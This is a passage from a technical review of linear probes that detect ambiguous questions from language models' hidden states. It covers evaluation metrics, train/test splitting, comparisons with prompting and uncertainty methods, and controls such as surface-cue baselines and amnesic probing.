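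The clean solution is to choose the layer on separate questions. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 TriviaQA questions for this, split them into three parts, and tested each part with probes trained on the other two. They then used the chosen layer on all their other data. They also report that picking the best layer for each dataset instead raises the AUROC, a measure of how well scores rank the two classes, from 0.835 to 0.979 for Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic questions, though most of the other gains are much smaller. Some of the improvement reflects real differences between layers, but a researcher who looked only at the best layer could not tell how much.

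Zhang and colleagues use layer 14 for all three models without explaining why. The accuracy they report for each layer levels off before layer 5, so the choice probably matters little. Liu and colleagues train a probe at each layer and keep the one with the highest AUROC, but they don't say which questions they measured it on. The selected layers are 32 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and 11 for Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, another Llama model of the same size. Layers this far apart suggest that several score almost equally well and that chance partly decides which comes first. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.5 on validation sets, but they don't say where those questions came from either.

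Splitting paired questions requires more care than splitting unrelated ones. If "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" is in the training set, its rewrite with "NBA" should be there too. The probe then can't use what the two questions share to tell them apart, and the test consists entirely of unfamiliar questions. Liu and colleagues do this. They sampled 240 questions for training and used both versions of each, and they took the test questions from separate splits of the original exam datasets. (They also describe the training set as 960 samples, which fits if they took 240 questions from each of two datasets.)

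Zhang and colleagues report shuffling each set before dividing it into 400 training and 1,000 test questions per class, and they don't mention keeping pairs together. If they shuffled the ambiguous and clear questions separately and had exactly 1,400 of each, about 29% of the test questions had their partner in the training set. This probably did not inflate their accuracy. The partner has nearly the same wording but the opposite label, so a probe that memorized it would tend to get the test question wrong.

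Repeated questions would be a more serious problem. SituatedQA attaches several dates or places to the same question, so "Who was the president?" could enter the data more than once, always with the label "ambiguous". If one copy were in the training set and another in the test set, a probe that memorized the first would classify the second correctly. Zhang and colleagues don't report removing repeats. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which probes for errors in a model's answers, shows a way to avoid both problems by keeping each group of related items together when splitting the data and choosing the layer within those groups.

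### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Suppose a probe gives three ambiguous questions the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and three clear ones 0.7, 0.55 and 0.1.

Accuracy is the share of questions that the probe classifies correctly. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe classifies the first five questions as ambiguous. Four of its six classifications are correct, so its accuracy is 67%. Both main studies test on equal numbers of ambiguous and clear questions, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

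AUROC doesn't depend on a cut-off. It is the share of all ambiguous–clear pairings in which the ambiguous question has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Only one of the nine pairings here is in the wrong order, with the ambiguous question at 0.6 and the clear one at 0.7, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. This is higher than the accuracy because the probe ranks the questions well but scores the clear ones too high for a cut-off of 0.5. Since only the order matters, AUROC is the same with or without the sigmoid, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues note, and it works equally well for scores based on the difference between class means.

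Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether the scores work as probabilities. Of the questions that a probe scores around 0.8, about 80% should be ambiguous. To calculate it, one sorts the questions into groups by score and compares each group's average score, $\bar{p}_m$, with the share that are actually ambiguous, $\bar{u}_m$. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each group:

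$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left|\bar{p}_m - \bar{u}_m\right|$$

If the scores are split into two groups at 0.5, the lower group has an average score of 0.1 and no ambiguous questions, so its gap is 0.1. The upper group has an average score of 0.71, and 60% of its questions are ambiguous, so its gap is 0.11. These gaps give an ECE of about 0.11. The result depends on the number of groups, which Liu and colleagues don't state.

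The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and the label:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - u_i)^2$$

For the six questions it is about 0.17. A perfect probe scores 0, and one that always outputs 0.5 scores 0.25.

A probe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. On a balanced test set, a probe that always outputs 0.5 has a perfect ECE of zero, although it cannot tell ambiguous questions from clear ones. A probe that gives every ambiguous question 0.51 and every clear one 0.49 has perfect accuracy and AUROC but an ECE of 0.49. Liu and colleagues report AUROC, ECE and the Brier score in their main comparison. On MedExQA, their probe for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct has an AUROC above 0.99 but an ECE of 0.25. It ranks questions almost perfectly, but a score of 0.8 from it does not mean an 80% chance of ambiguity.

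Zhang and colleagues report accuracy, precision and recall. Recall is the share of a class that the probe finds, and precision is the share of its predictions of that class that are right. The paper averages both measures over the two classes. For Llama on AmbigQA, its figures of 90.65% accuracy and 91.79% average precision imply that the probe recognizes about 99% of one class but only 82% of the other. The averages don't show which class is which, so most of the errors could be either ambiguous questions the probe missed or unambiguous questions it labeled ambiguous.

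The balance between ambiguous and clear questions also matters when a probe is used in practice. Suppose a probe classifies 90% of each class correctly, but only 100 of every 1,000 questions that users ask are ambiguous. It will flag as ambiguous 90 of those 100 questions and 90 of the 900 clear ones. Its accuracy is still 90%, but if every flag triggers a request for clarification, half of the requests will be about questions that were already clear.

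## How accurately probes detect ambiguity

Probes that use the full hidden state classify 91% to 97% of search questions correctly, and their AUROC on medical questions sometimes exceeds 0.999. Prompting the same models, or measuring how uncertain their answers are, works far less well, partly because of how researchers set up the comparison.

### Search questions

Zhang and colleagues trained one probe for each combination of model and dataset, using 800 questions to train it and 2,000 to test it. The table gives each probe's accuracy, along with the best result from four detectors that use the model's output instead of its hidden states.

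| Model | AmbigQA, probe | AmbigQA, best output-based detector | SituatedQA, probe | SituatedQA, best output-based detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 93.30% | 59.50% | 94.14% | 62.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.65% | 60.28% | 95.40% | 55.75% |
| Gemma 7B | 95.25% | 55.75% | 97.10% | 61.30% |

The weakest probe misclassified 187 of its 2,000 test questions, and the strongest misclassified 58. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so Gemma's lead over Llama on AmbigQA is real for questions of this kind, but Mistral's scores on the two datasets are too close to tell apart. Gemma has the smallest hidden states of the three models, so its better scores do not come from giving the probe more coordinates to fit.

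All three models score higher on SituatedQA than on AmbigQA, perhaps because stock phrases such as "as of 2017" reveal which SituatedQA questions are clear. AmbigQA's rewrites vary more, so its scores are stronger evidence that probes detect ambiguity.

### Medical questions

Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two medical models, Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B and BioMistral-7B. They trained their probes on 960 examples from MedQA and MedMCQA, and none from MedExQA. This table gives each probe's AUROC, with the highest AUROC among six other methods in brackets.

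| Model | CV-MedQA | CV-MedMCQA | CV-MedExQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9998 (0.8281) | 0.9999 (0.7190) | 0.9987 (0.7056) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9891 (0.7487) | 0.9690 (0.6011) | 0.8867 (0.6497) |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 0.9977 (0.6341) | 0.9911 (0.5833) | 0.9553 (0.5905) |
| BioMistral-7B | 0.9997 (0.7554) | 0.9958 (0.5361) | 0.9780 (0.6410) |

One can't compare these numbers directly with the accuracies on search questions. But if a probe's scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an accuracy of $A$ at the best cut-off corresponds to

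$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The accuracies of 90.65% to 97.10% that Zhang and colleagues report would then correspond to an AUROC of 0.969 to 0.996. This is about the same range as the medical probes reach on CV-MedQA and CV-MedMCQA.

Qwen's probe has an AUROC of 0.9999, which is higher than a perfect detector of ambiguity should get. In the human check of CV-MedBench, each judge rejected 4% of the rewritten questions as not ambiguous. If 4% of the rewritten questions in the test set are also unambiguous, a detector that responded only to ambiguity would score them like clear questions, and they would outrank a clear question only half the time. Its AUROC would be 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.98. Unless the judges were wrong about nearly every question they rejected, Qwen's probe must also use some other difference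 between exam questions and their rewrites.

Liu and colleagues allowed the rewriting model to return a question unchanged but do not report how often it did. The AUROC of 0.9999 on CV-MedMCQA indicates that this almost never happened. An unchanged question would on average outrank only half of the clear questions, so a score this high allows for about one unchanged question among the 2,816 in the dataset.

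### Transfer to other medical questions

All four probes do worst on CV-MedExQA, the set with unfamiliar specialties. The drop is tiny for Qwen but substantial for Llama, whose probe ranks a clear question above an ambiguous one in about one in nine pairings. Liu and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset at a time, with these results for three of the models:

| Model | Trained on | CV-MedQA | CV-MedMCQA | CV-MedExQA |
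|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedQA | 0.9998 | 0.9965 | 0.9996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MedMCQA | 0.9980 | 0.9998 | 0.9996 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedQA | 0.9959 | 0.8944 | 0.8639 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MedMCQA | 0.9785 | 0.9993 | 0.9927 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | MedQA | 0.9962 | 0.8742 | 0.8564 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | MedMCQA | 0.9860 | 0.9971 | 0.9661 |

For both Llama models, a probe trained on MedMCQA transferred much better than one trained on MedQA. BioMistral's probe, when trained on MedQA, also fell to about 0.92 on the other two sets. One possible explanation is that rewriting a MedQA question mostly meant deleting measurements such as blood pressure. A probe could then learn to detect measurements, which would help less on questions that never had many.

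The table also shows that Llama's low score in the main comparison depended on the probe's training questions. Its probe scored 0.8867 on CV-MedExQA after training on both datasets but 0.9927 after training on MedMCQA alone. Llama's hidden states therefore contain a direction that separates those questions almost perfectly, but training on both datasets did not find it. Liu and colleagues suggest that Qwen does best because its hidden states capture the distinction better. However, changing the training questions raised Llama's score by 0.106, which is more than the remaining gap to Qwen.

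The rewriting model followed the same instructions to make the ambiguous questions in all three sets, so CV-MedExQA has new topics but the same kinds of omission and probably the same writing style. The results show that the probes do not depend on the medical topic, but a probe that detected the rewriting model's style would transfer just as well. Vague questions written by real patients would be a harder test.

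Calibration transfers less well than ranking. The expected calibration error ranges from 0.04 to 0.19 on CV-MedQA and from 0.18 to 0.25 on CV-MedExQA. For Qwen, the main problem is that the scores have shifted relative to the cut-off. Choosing a new cut-off on some labeled questions from the new specialty could correct much of this.

The probes need few training examples. Liu and colleagues started with 1,600 questions, each in two versions, and gradually reduced the resulting 3,200 examples. On CV-MedQA and CV-MedMCQA, most models were already close to their best AUROC with 160 to 320 examples. On CV-MedExQA, performance leveled off at 640 to 1,280 examples. Even with 64 examples, the probes beat all six rival methods.

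A probe can learn from so few examples only if the two classes differ a lot along the main directions in which hidden states vary. This fits the plots of Qwen's hidden states, where the classes form separate clusters. Ambiguity might cause such a large difference, but so might replacing clinical notes with everyday language.

### Prompting, entropy and repeated sampling

Zhang and colleagues tested three kinds of output-based detectors. CLAM shows the model five questions labeled as ambiguous or not and asks it to label a new one. Two prompts from CLAMBER, one with worked examples, tell the model either to answer or to ask a clarifying question. If the model asks one, the original question is classified as ambiguous. InfoGain has the model rewrite the question more specifically and compares the entropy of its output for the two versions. If the average entropy is more than 0.5 lower for the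 rewrite, InfoGain classifies the original as ambiguous.

Their accuracies range from 47% to 62%. Zhang and colleagues also report F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the two classes. A detector that gives every question the same label has an F1 of 66.7% for one class and zero for the other, which averages to 33.3%. Mistral with the simpler CLAMBER prompt had an average F1 of 34.36% on AmbigQA, and Gemma with CLAM had 35.72%, so both must have given nearly every question the same label.

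InfoGain has a similar problem with Llama. Its accuracy of 54.25% and average F1 of 45.19% on AmbigQA imply that it gave about nine in ten questions the same label. Zhang and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 from earlier work for all three models. A cut-off fitted to Llama might have worked better, whereas the probe's cut-off is fitted automatically during training.

Liu and colleagues compared their probe with a different set of six methods. Two use the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Semantic entropy and a related method called SAR generate several answers and measure how much their meanings differ. RAUQ combines output probabilities with patterns of attention, and ASK4CONF asks the model to rate how clear the question is from 0 to 1. ASK4CONF was the best of the six overall, but its AUROC varied from 0.83 for Qwen on CV-MedQA to 0.44 for BioMistral on CV-MedMCQA.

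Liu and colleagues report an average improvement of 49.24% for the probe. This matches the average of twelve ratios, each dividing the probe's AUROC by that of the best rival for the same model and dataset. The percentage is hard to interpret because random guessing already gives an AUROC of about 0.5. Across the twelve cases, the probe averages 0.98 and the best rival 0.67.

The probe has a clearer advantage in speed. Processing a question with the probe took 1.05 to 1.22 seconds, depending on the model, about as long as generating one ordinary answer. Semantic entropy, SAR and RAUQ took 10 to 35 seconds.

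The accuracy comparison is uneven because the probes were trained on hundreds of labeled questions from the same sources as the test questions, while most of the rival methods had no labels. From the labels, a probe also learns whether a high or low value of a signal indicates ambiguity. For Llama on CV-MedQA, one of the token-probability methods had an AUROC of 0.32, meaning it usually rated clear questions as more uncertain than ambiguous ones. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.68, higher than every other rival except ASK4CONF, but nobody would know to reverse them without labeled questions.

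A probe also learns a dataset's definition of ambiguity from its labels. One of the ambiguous examples in the CLAM prompt is "Who was the first woman to make a solo flight across this ocean?", which plainly omits the ocean's name. A model that follows this example might reasonably call "Who is the current prime minister of iraq?" clear. Zhang and colleagues count that question as ambiguous, so the model would be marked wrong for using a different definition.

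Most of the methods that Liu and colleagues compare measure uncertainty of every kind, including the model's ignorance of medicine. The multiple-choice format may also put these methods at a disadvantage. Qwen still chose the right answer from four options for 64% of the ambiguous questions in CV-MedExQA. When the options make the intended answer this easy to guess, repeated samples may differ little.

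These methods also did badly in a study that did not propose a trained probe. Chen and colleagues tested models from 4 to 27 billion parameters on 500 AmbigQA questions, each with a Wikipedia passage attached. Direct prompting, semantic entropy and two other sampling methods had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.56. Their own method, which makes small changes to a question, such as replacing a word with a synonym or adding "Hey so" at the start, and checks whether the answers differ, had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.63. The largest model, Gemma 3 27B, did no better than the smallest.

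Chen and colleagues think the attached passages partly explain the rival methods' poor performance, because a passage can lead the model to choose the same reading every time. Their results still suggest that these methods are weak for reasons beyond how Zhang or Liu and their colleagues ran them. A model's answers seem to reveal little about whether a question is ambiguous, at least when a method has no labeled examples.

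### Detectors trained on the same labels

A comparison is fairer when every detector gets the same labeled questions. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) make such a comparison in *AmbiSteer* for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. For example, "What is the man holding?" is ambiguous if the image shows several men. They tested three newer models of about 8 billion parameters: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2. Their probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of the final prompt token, and they chose the layer by cross-validation within the training questions.

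They compared Qwen3-VL's probe with a classifier that sees only which words the question contains, and with classifiers built on four older models that process images and text. These are the accuracies on two datasets, each with 300 ambiguous and 300 clear test questions:

| Detector | ClearVQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Qwen3-VL | 77.2% | 93.8% |
| Older image-and-text models | 59.7–66.3% | 88.5–91.7% |
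| Words of the question only | 59.2% | 83.7% |

The probe is still the most accurate method, but it leads the next best by 11 percentage points on ClearVQA and only 2 on AQuA, compared with the 30 or more that Zhang and colleagues report. With 600 test questions, a 2-point lead could be chance. The word-based classifier labels 84% of the AQuA questions correctly without using the image, so the wording of those questions largely reveals whether they are ambiguous.

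AQuA also shows that whether a question counts as ambiguous depends on the definition. It sorts questions into four levels, and at the second level the question doesn't identify what it refers to but the image does. Riedler and colleagues count these questions as clear. Chen and colleagues used 720 AQuA questions, 540 labeled ambiguous and 180 labeled clear. If their sample has equal numbers from each level, they must have counted the second level as ambiguous. A probe can learn either convention from its training labels, but a method without labels has nothing to indicate which one applies.

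The ClearVQA result is more informative because its labels come from an annotator's judgments. ClearVQA contains clear questions that a language model blurred, much like those in Liu and colleagues' CV-MedBench. For *AmbiSteer*, an annotator reviewed 1,928 of the blurred questions alongside their images and judged only 51.6% of them ambiguous. In another 32.8%, the image still made it obvious what the question was about. Riedler and colleagues discarded the rest, which were uncertain or of poor quality.

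The clear class consisted of questions that stayed clear after being rewritten to make them ambiguous. Both classes had gone through the same rewriting, so a detector could not succeed by recognizing rewritten text. Here the word-based classifier is not far above guessing, while the probe reaches 77.2%. Probes on the other two models score 78.0% and 78.3%, so the result does not depend on one model.

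This score is good evidence that hidden states carry information about ambiguity beyond the wording and style of the question, but it is well below the 91% to 97% that Zhang and colleagues found. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a vision-language model has to find the possible referents in an image, and a single annotator's labels probably contain mistakes that lower any detector's score. Even so, the gap suggests that probes on text questions might lose a good part of their accuracy if the ambiguous and unambiguous questions came from the same source.

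*Trick or Neat* (2025) extends the comparison of prompting and probing to linguistic ambiguity, such as words with two meanings and sentences with two possible structures. Its dataset includes versions of the ambiguous material altered by, for example, changing the word order or substituting synonyms. Direct prompting did not reliably identify the ambiguity, but linear probes sometimes exceeded 90% accuracy.

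Zhang et al., Liu et al. and Riedler et al. all probed models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Riedler et al. list this as a limitation because larger models might behave differently. The largest model Chen et al. tested was Gemma 3 27B, but they did not train a probe on it.

### Where in the model the signal appears

Zhang and colleagues trained a probe at every layer and found that accuracy rises quickly and levels off before layer 5 in all three models. Liu and colleagues found the highest AUROC at layers 8 to 12 for Qwen and Bio-Medical-Llama, but at layers 28 to 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and BioMistral. Both studies used the same Llama model, so a difference between models cannot explain why the signal seems to appear early in one study and late in the other.

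The two findings may not conflict, because one study reports where AUROC levels off and the other reports where it peaks. If Llama's AUROC reached 0.98 by layer 5 and then varied between 0.98 and 0.99, both findings would be correct.

Whether a probe uses the average over all tokens or only the last token could also matter. Zhang and colleagues use the average, which contains something from every word even after the first layer. Liu and colleagues use the last token, which at that point holds little more than a weighted mixture of barely processed words, so a probe on it should reach its best performance at a later layer.

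Probe accuracy also depends on the questions. Riedler and colleagues probed Qwen3-VL at the same token position on two datasets. On AQuA, accuracy was 88.8% at the first layer and 95.1% at the best layer. On ClearVQA, it rose from 63.9% to 80.2%. These figures come from cross-validation, so they are slightly higher than the test accuracies. Riedler and colleagues suggest that AQuA may contain stronger surface cues.

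Their word-based classifier supports this explanation. It scores 83.7% on AQuA and 59.2% on ClearVQA, each about five percentage points below the first-layer probe. That probe therefore seems to detect little more than which words the question contains. The later layers add much more on ClearVQA, where the words alone are not enough to identify ambiguity.

Zhang and colleagues find that probe accuracy levels off before layer 5, and conclude that models recognize ambiguity in the shallow layers. But accuracy would probably also level off this early if the probe could predict most of the labels from the wording of the questions. A model probably needs more layers to recognize ambiguity that takes knowledge to notice, as in the question about Clay Matthews. If many of the cases the probe detects were of this kind, its accuracy should keep rising after layer 5.

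Training a word-based classifier on the same 800 questions would help decide between these explanations. If its accuracy came close to 90%, the early plateau would be weak evidence about how the model processes ambiguity. If its accuracy stayed near 60%, as on ClearVQA, the first few layers would be capturing information beyond which words a question contains.

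## What high accuracy shows, and the controls it needs

A probe that classifies 93% of new questions correctly might support any of four claims, roughly in order of strength:

1. A linear probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether a question has the label "ambiguous".
2. The probe does this better than a classifier that sees only surface cues, such as the question's length or the words in it.
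3. The same weights also detect ambiguous questions of other kinds and from other sources.
4. The information affects how the model replies.

High test accuracy alone shows only that a probe can separate the clear questions from the ambiguous ones in that test set. If every clear question in the set were longer than every ambiguous one, a probe that detected only length could be 100% accurate. But a word count would do just as well, and the probe would mistake short, clear questions such as "Who wrote Hamlet?" for ambiguous ones. Length might also have no effect on the model's replies.

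### Why the first claim is weak

A model computes its hidden states from the text of the question, and almost nothing in the text is lost on the way. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, turn this observation into a proof. Let $A$ be the label, $S$ the text and $R$ the hidden states. The mutual information $I(A;R)$ is the number of bits that $R$ provides about $A$. Computing $R$ from $S$ cannot add information about the label, so $I(A;R)$ is at most $I(A;S)$. But if no two texts produce the same hidden states, one could in principle work back from $R$ to the text, so the computation has not removed any information either:

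$$I(A;R) = I(A;S)$$

Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT and grammatical labels. They assume that different sentences produce different hidden states, which is a mild assumption because two sentences have practically no chance of producing exactly the same long list of real numbers. The same reasoning should apply to Llama's hidden states, and even to those of an untrained model with random weights. If a question's ambiguity can be determined from its text, it can also be determined from the hidden states, whatever the model has learned.

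Defenders of probing reply that the proof concerns what someone could recover with unlimited effort, whereas a linear probe can only take a weighted sum. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a simple probe may show that a model arranges information so that its later parts can easily use it. In the question about Clay Matthews, for example, his name is in the text, but a weighted sum of word counts cannot reveal that two players share it unless the training questions include him. If a linear probe recognized such cases among names absent from its training questions, the knowledge would have to come from the model. The reply is weaker for "What's the capital?", where the wording itself shows the problem. Neither main study reports accuracy separately for these two kinds of question.

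Pimentel and colleagues point out that measuring how easily a probe can extract a property is more complicated than counting the probe's layers, but they don't offer a measure. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes one, the number of bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The message is longer if the probe needs many examples or a complicated rule. By this standard, the medical probes that Liu and colleagues trained on 64 examples would do well. But a rule such as "questions with numbers in them are clear" can also make the message short, so ease of extraction doesn't show whether a probe detects ambiguity or a surface cue.

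Pimentel and colleagues' experiments show why a probe's result should be compared with a baseline. They measured how much uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained when a probe used BERT's vector for that word. In English, the uncertainty fell from 3.61 bits to 0.23. With fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, it fell to 0.39 bits, so BERT's use of context contributed only 0.16 bits. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, BERT's advantage was still at most about 12% of the initial uncertainty.

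### Control tasks and untrained models

A good score can come from the probe's own learning as well as from the hidden states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, separate the two by giving the same kind of probe a meaningless task. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and with 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it fixed. If "dog" drew "verb", then every "dog" in the data counted as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

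| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on real parts of speech, but the neural network is far better at memorizing arbitrary ones, so its accuracy on the real ones is weaker evidence about ELMo. On a second task, linking each word to the one it depends on in the sentence, a network of this kind did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Linear probes were the most selective, which supports their use in both main studies on ambiguity. Even so, a linear probe memorized a random label for most words.

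Hewitt and Liang also ran ELMo's word vectors through a network with random weights. A linear probe on this untrained network identified 96.3% of the parts of speech, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% for the first and second trained layers. Most of the accuracy therefore came from word identity. Although the accuracies were nearly equal, selectivity was 31.4 for the second trained layer and only 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang therefore argue that probes on the trained layer depend less on word identity.

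An untrained copy of Llama would be a useful control for ambiguity probes, but neither main study reports one. With random weights, each token's vector is close to an arbitrary code for that token, so the average over a question's tokens is roughly a list of its words. If a probe scored 85% on these averages, the words alone would be enough to reach 85% accuracy.

Control tasks are harder to transfer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes the control as giving random labels to the inputs and takes high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. This doesn't work for whole questions, because each one normally appears only once. Words recur in the test data, so a probe can reuse the random labels it memorized for them. A probe trained on randomly labeled questions would score about 50% on new ones, which would give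 Mistral's 93.3% on AmbigQA a selectivity of about 43 points. A probe that detected only question length could get the same result.

A useful control must preserve the cue that a probe may be relying on. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's written reasoning into another run will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, which tests how easily the probe can read position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success. Probes trained on the real labels beat those trained on shuffled labels by an average of 0.284 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263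 for Qwen2.5 7B, so they detect more than position.

The same shuffle would work for question length. Suppose 70% of the eight-word questions in a dataset are ambiguous and 70% of the twelve-word questions are clear. Shuffling the labels among questions of equal length preserves these proportions but removes any other link between question and label. A probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels could reach at most about 70%, by detecting length. If a probe trained and tested on the true labels scored 93%, length could not account for the other 23 points.

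Pimentel and colleagues dispute the logic of control tasks. They note that the ideal solution to Hewitt and Liang's task is a lookup table, so choosing the most selective probe means choosing one that is bad at memorizing. They see no reason to penalize memorization, because knowing a language involves a lot of it. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. This made it look like the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A trained model may make even random labels easier to learn, in which case accuracy on the control task does not measure the probe alone.

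### Removing what a probe reads

None of these controls tests the fourth claim, that the information affects the model's replies. Yonatan Belinkov's review of probing, *Probing Classifiers* (2021), discusses this weakness. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) directly tests whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the hidden states and measuring how the model's predictions change.

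For a single direction $w$, the removal is a subtraction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

In the earlier two-coordinate example, the weights 1 and −1 separated the ambiguous question at (2, 1) from the clear one at (1, 2). Removing that direction moves both points to (1.5, 1.5), so no classifier can tell them apart. In a real model, other directions usually still predict the label, so one has to keep training new probes and removing their directions until linear probes fail.

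Elazar and colleagues applied their method to BERT and found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much that property mattered for BERT's predictions. Probe accuracy of 97% is therefore no better evidence that a model uses a property than accuracy of 80%.

To test whether a model uses the probe's direction to respond to ambiguity, one could remove that direction and count how often the model still asks for clarification. If the rate didn't change, the model would not need the direction to respond to ambiguity. Even if it fell, the direction might represent something like length instead of ambiguity. Neither main study includes this test, though Zhang and colleagues do the reverse, called steering, by adding a direction to the hidden states.

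### Surface cues in the ambiguity datasets

The controls matter most where the two classes differ in several ways at once. The clearest case is CV-MedBench, which pairs exam questions with everyday rewrites. Liu and colleagues print seven pairs, six in the instructions for the rewriting model and one from the finished dataset. Five of the seven clear versions contain a number in digits, usually a patient's age, and none of the vague versions do. Someone with no medical knowledge could therefore label 12 of the 14 versions (86%) correctly by calling questions with digits clear and the rest vague.

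Seven pairs are too few for a reliable estimate, and the rule would fail on exam questions that never mention an age or a measurement. But the rewriting model was given six of these pairs as examples, so the pattern probably recurs in its output. A word-based classifier could also use phrases like "presents with", which are typical of exam questions. Such a classifier would very likely do reasonably well on these data.

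Length is an uncertain cue to vagueness. In the pair from the finished dataset, the vague version is less than half as long as the specific one, but in four of the six pairs in the instructions, the vague version is longer. For example, "methotrexate" is one word, while "a new medication for joint pain" is six. A length baseline alone would therefore not be enough to determine whether the medical probes detect style.

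The same is true of AmbigQA, where clear questions seem to be only about 1.5 words longer on average, judging by the sample pairs. If the lengths in each class follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three words, the best length cut-off would classify about 60% of questions correctly. Reaching 93% would require an average gap of almost nine words. Length alone therefore probably can't explain the scores on AmbigQA, although names, years and corrected grammar together might explain much more. Length could still influence a probe through a single coordinate of the averaged hidden states, which matters for claims about individual neurons. In SituatedQA, any stock phrases would help a word-based classifier even more.

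Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report a baseline that uses only a question's length or words. They compare their probes with prompting and uncertainty measures, which tests whether probing extracts the information from a model better than those methods do, but not whether a classifier could do as well without the model. Among the studies of ambiguity discussed so far, only *AmbiSteer*, by Riedler and colleagues, trains a word-based classifier on the same questions as its probe.

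The gains on the two datasets compare differently in bits than in percentage points. If a classifier is right equally often for both classes, its accuracy determines how much of the label's one bit of uncertainty remains. On ClearVQA, the probe is 18 points more accurate than the word-based classifier and reduces the remaining uncertainty from 0.98 to 0.77 bits. On AQuA, accuracy rises by only 10 points, but the uncertainty falls further, from 0.64 to 0.34 bits, because the probe eliminates most of the word-based classifier's errors. The second claim therefore has support on both datasets, even though the words alone already allow fairly high accuracy on AQuA.

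*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) shows how to report such baselines for a related question, whether a model will solve a mathematics or coding problem. The probes use hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model generates anything. One baseline uses only the number of words in the problem. The other, TF-IDF, uses the words themselves and gives more weight to those that are rare in the dataset. Both baselines learn from the same labels as the probes, and the researchers tune the probes and both baselines on separate validation questions.

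The baselines show how much of the probes' accuracy simpler features could explain. The probes' predictions of how hard students find a problem have a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the true difficulty, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. TF-IDF reaches 0.72 to 0.74, so much of what the probe predicts is available from vocabulary alone. Length reaches only 0.15. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's own success on mathematics problems, the probe has an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. But for the general model Qwen2.5-1.5B, length has an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the linear probe. These figures are averages over three datasets, one of which has just 30 test problems, so the difference may be noise, but length may predict this model's success as well as the probe does.

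Anyone who copies this recipe for ambiguity should keep very common words in the TF-IDF baseline. Lugoloobi and colleagues delete them before computing TF-IDF, which makes sense for mathematics. But words such as "this", "most" and "in" may be among the most useful cues to ambiguity, and deleting them would make the baseline too easy to beat.

Measuring how much hidden states add to surface features also requires care. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. It put 24,576 hidden-state coordinates and a handful of surface features into one classifier, which gave the surface features almost no weight simply because there were so few of them. The combined classifier then scored about the same as one using hidden states alone, which could have been mistaken for evidence that the surface features were useless. Compressing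 the hidden states first fixed this. In a comparison across questions, a baseline of six question features and the model's output probabilities had an AUROC of 0.681, and the hidden states alone had 0.683. Adding the hidden states to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05, so the two carried different information despite their nearly equal scores.

A tougher test uses questions whose surface cues point to the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) applies this test to probes that predict which capabilities a user's request requires. On 220 requests with misleading wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B identified the requirement in question 79% of the time. A classifier based on short word sequences and one based on E5, a separate model that turns text into vectors, both scored about 62%. The comparison with E5 is especially useful because it tests whether the probed model provides information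 that a general-purpose text model does not.

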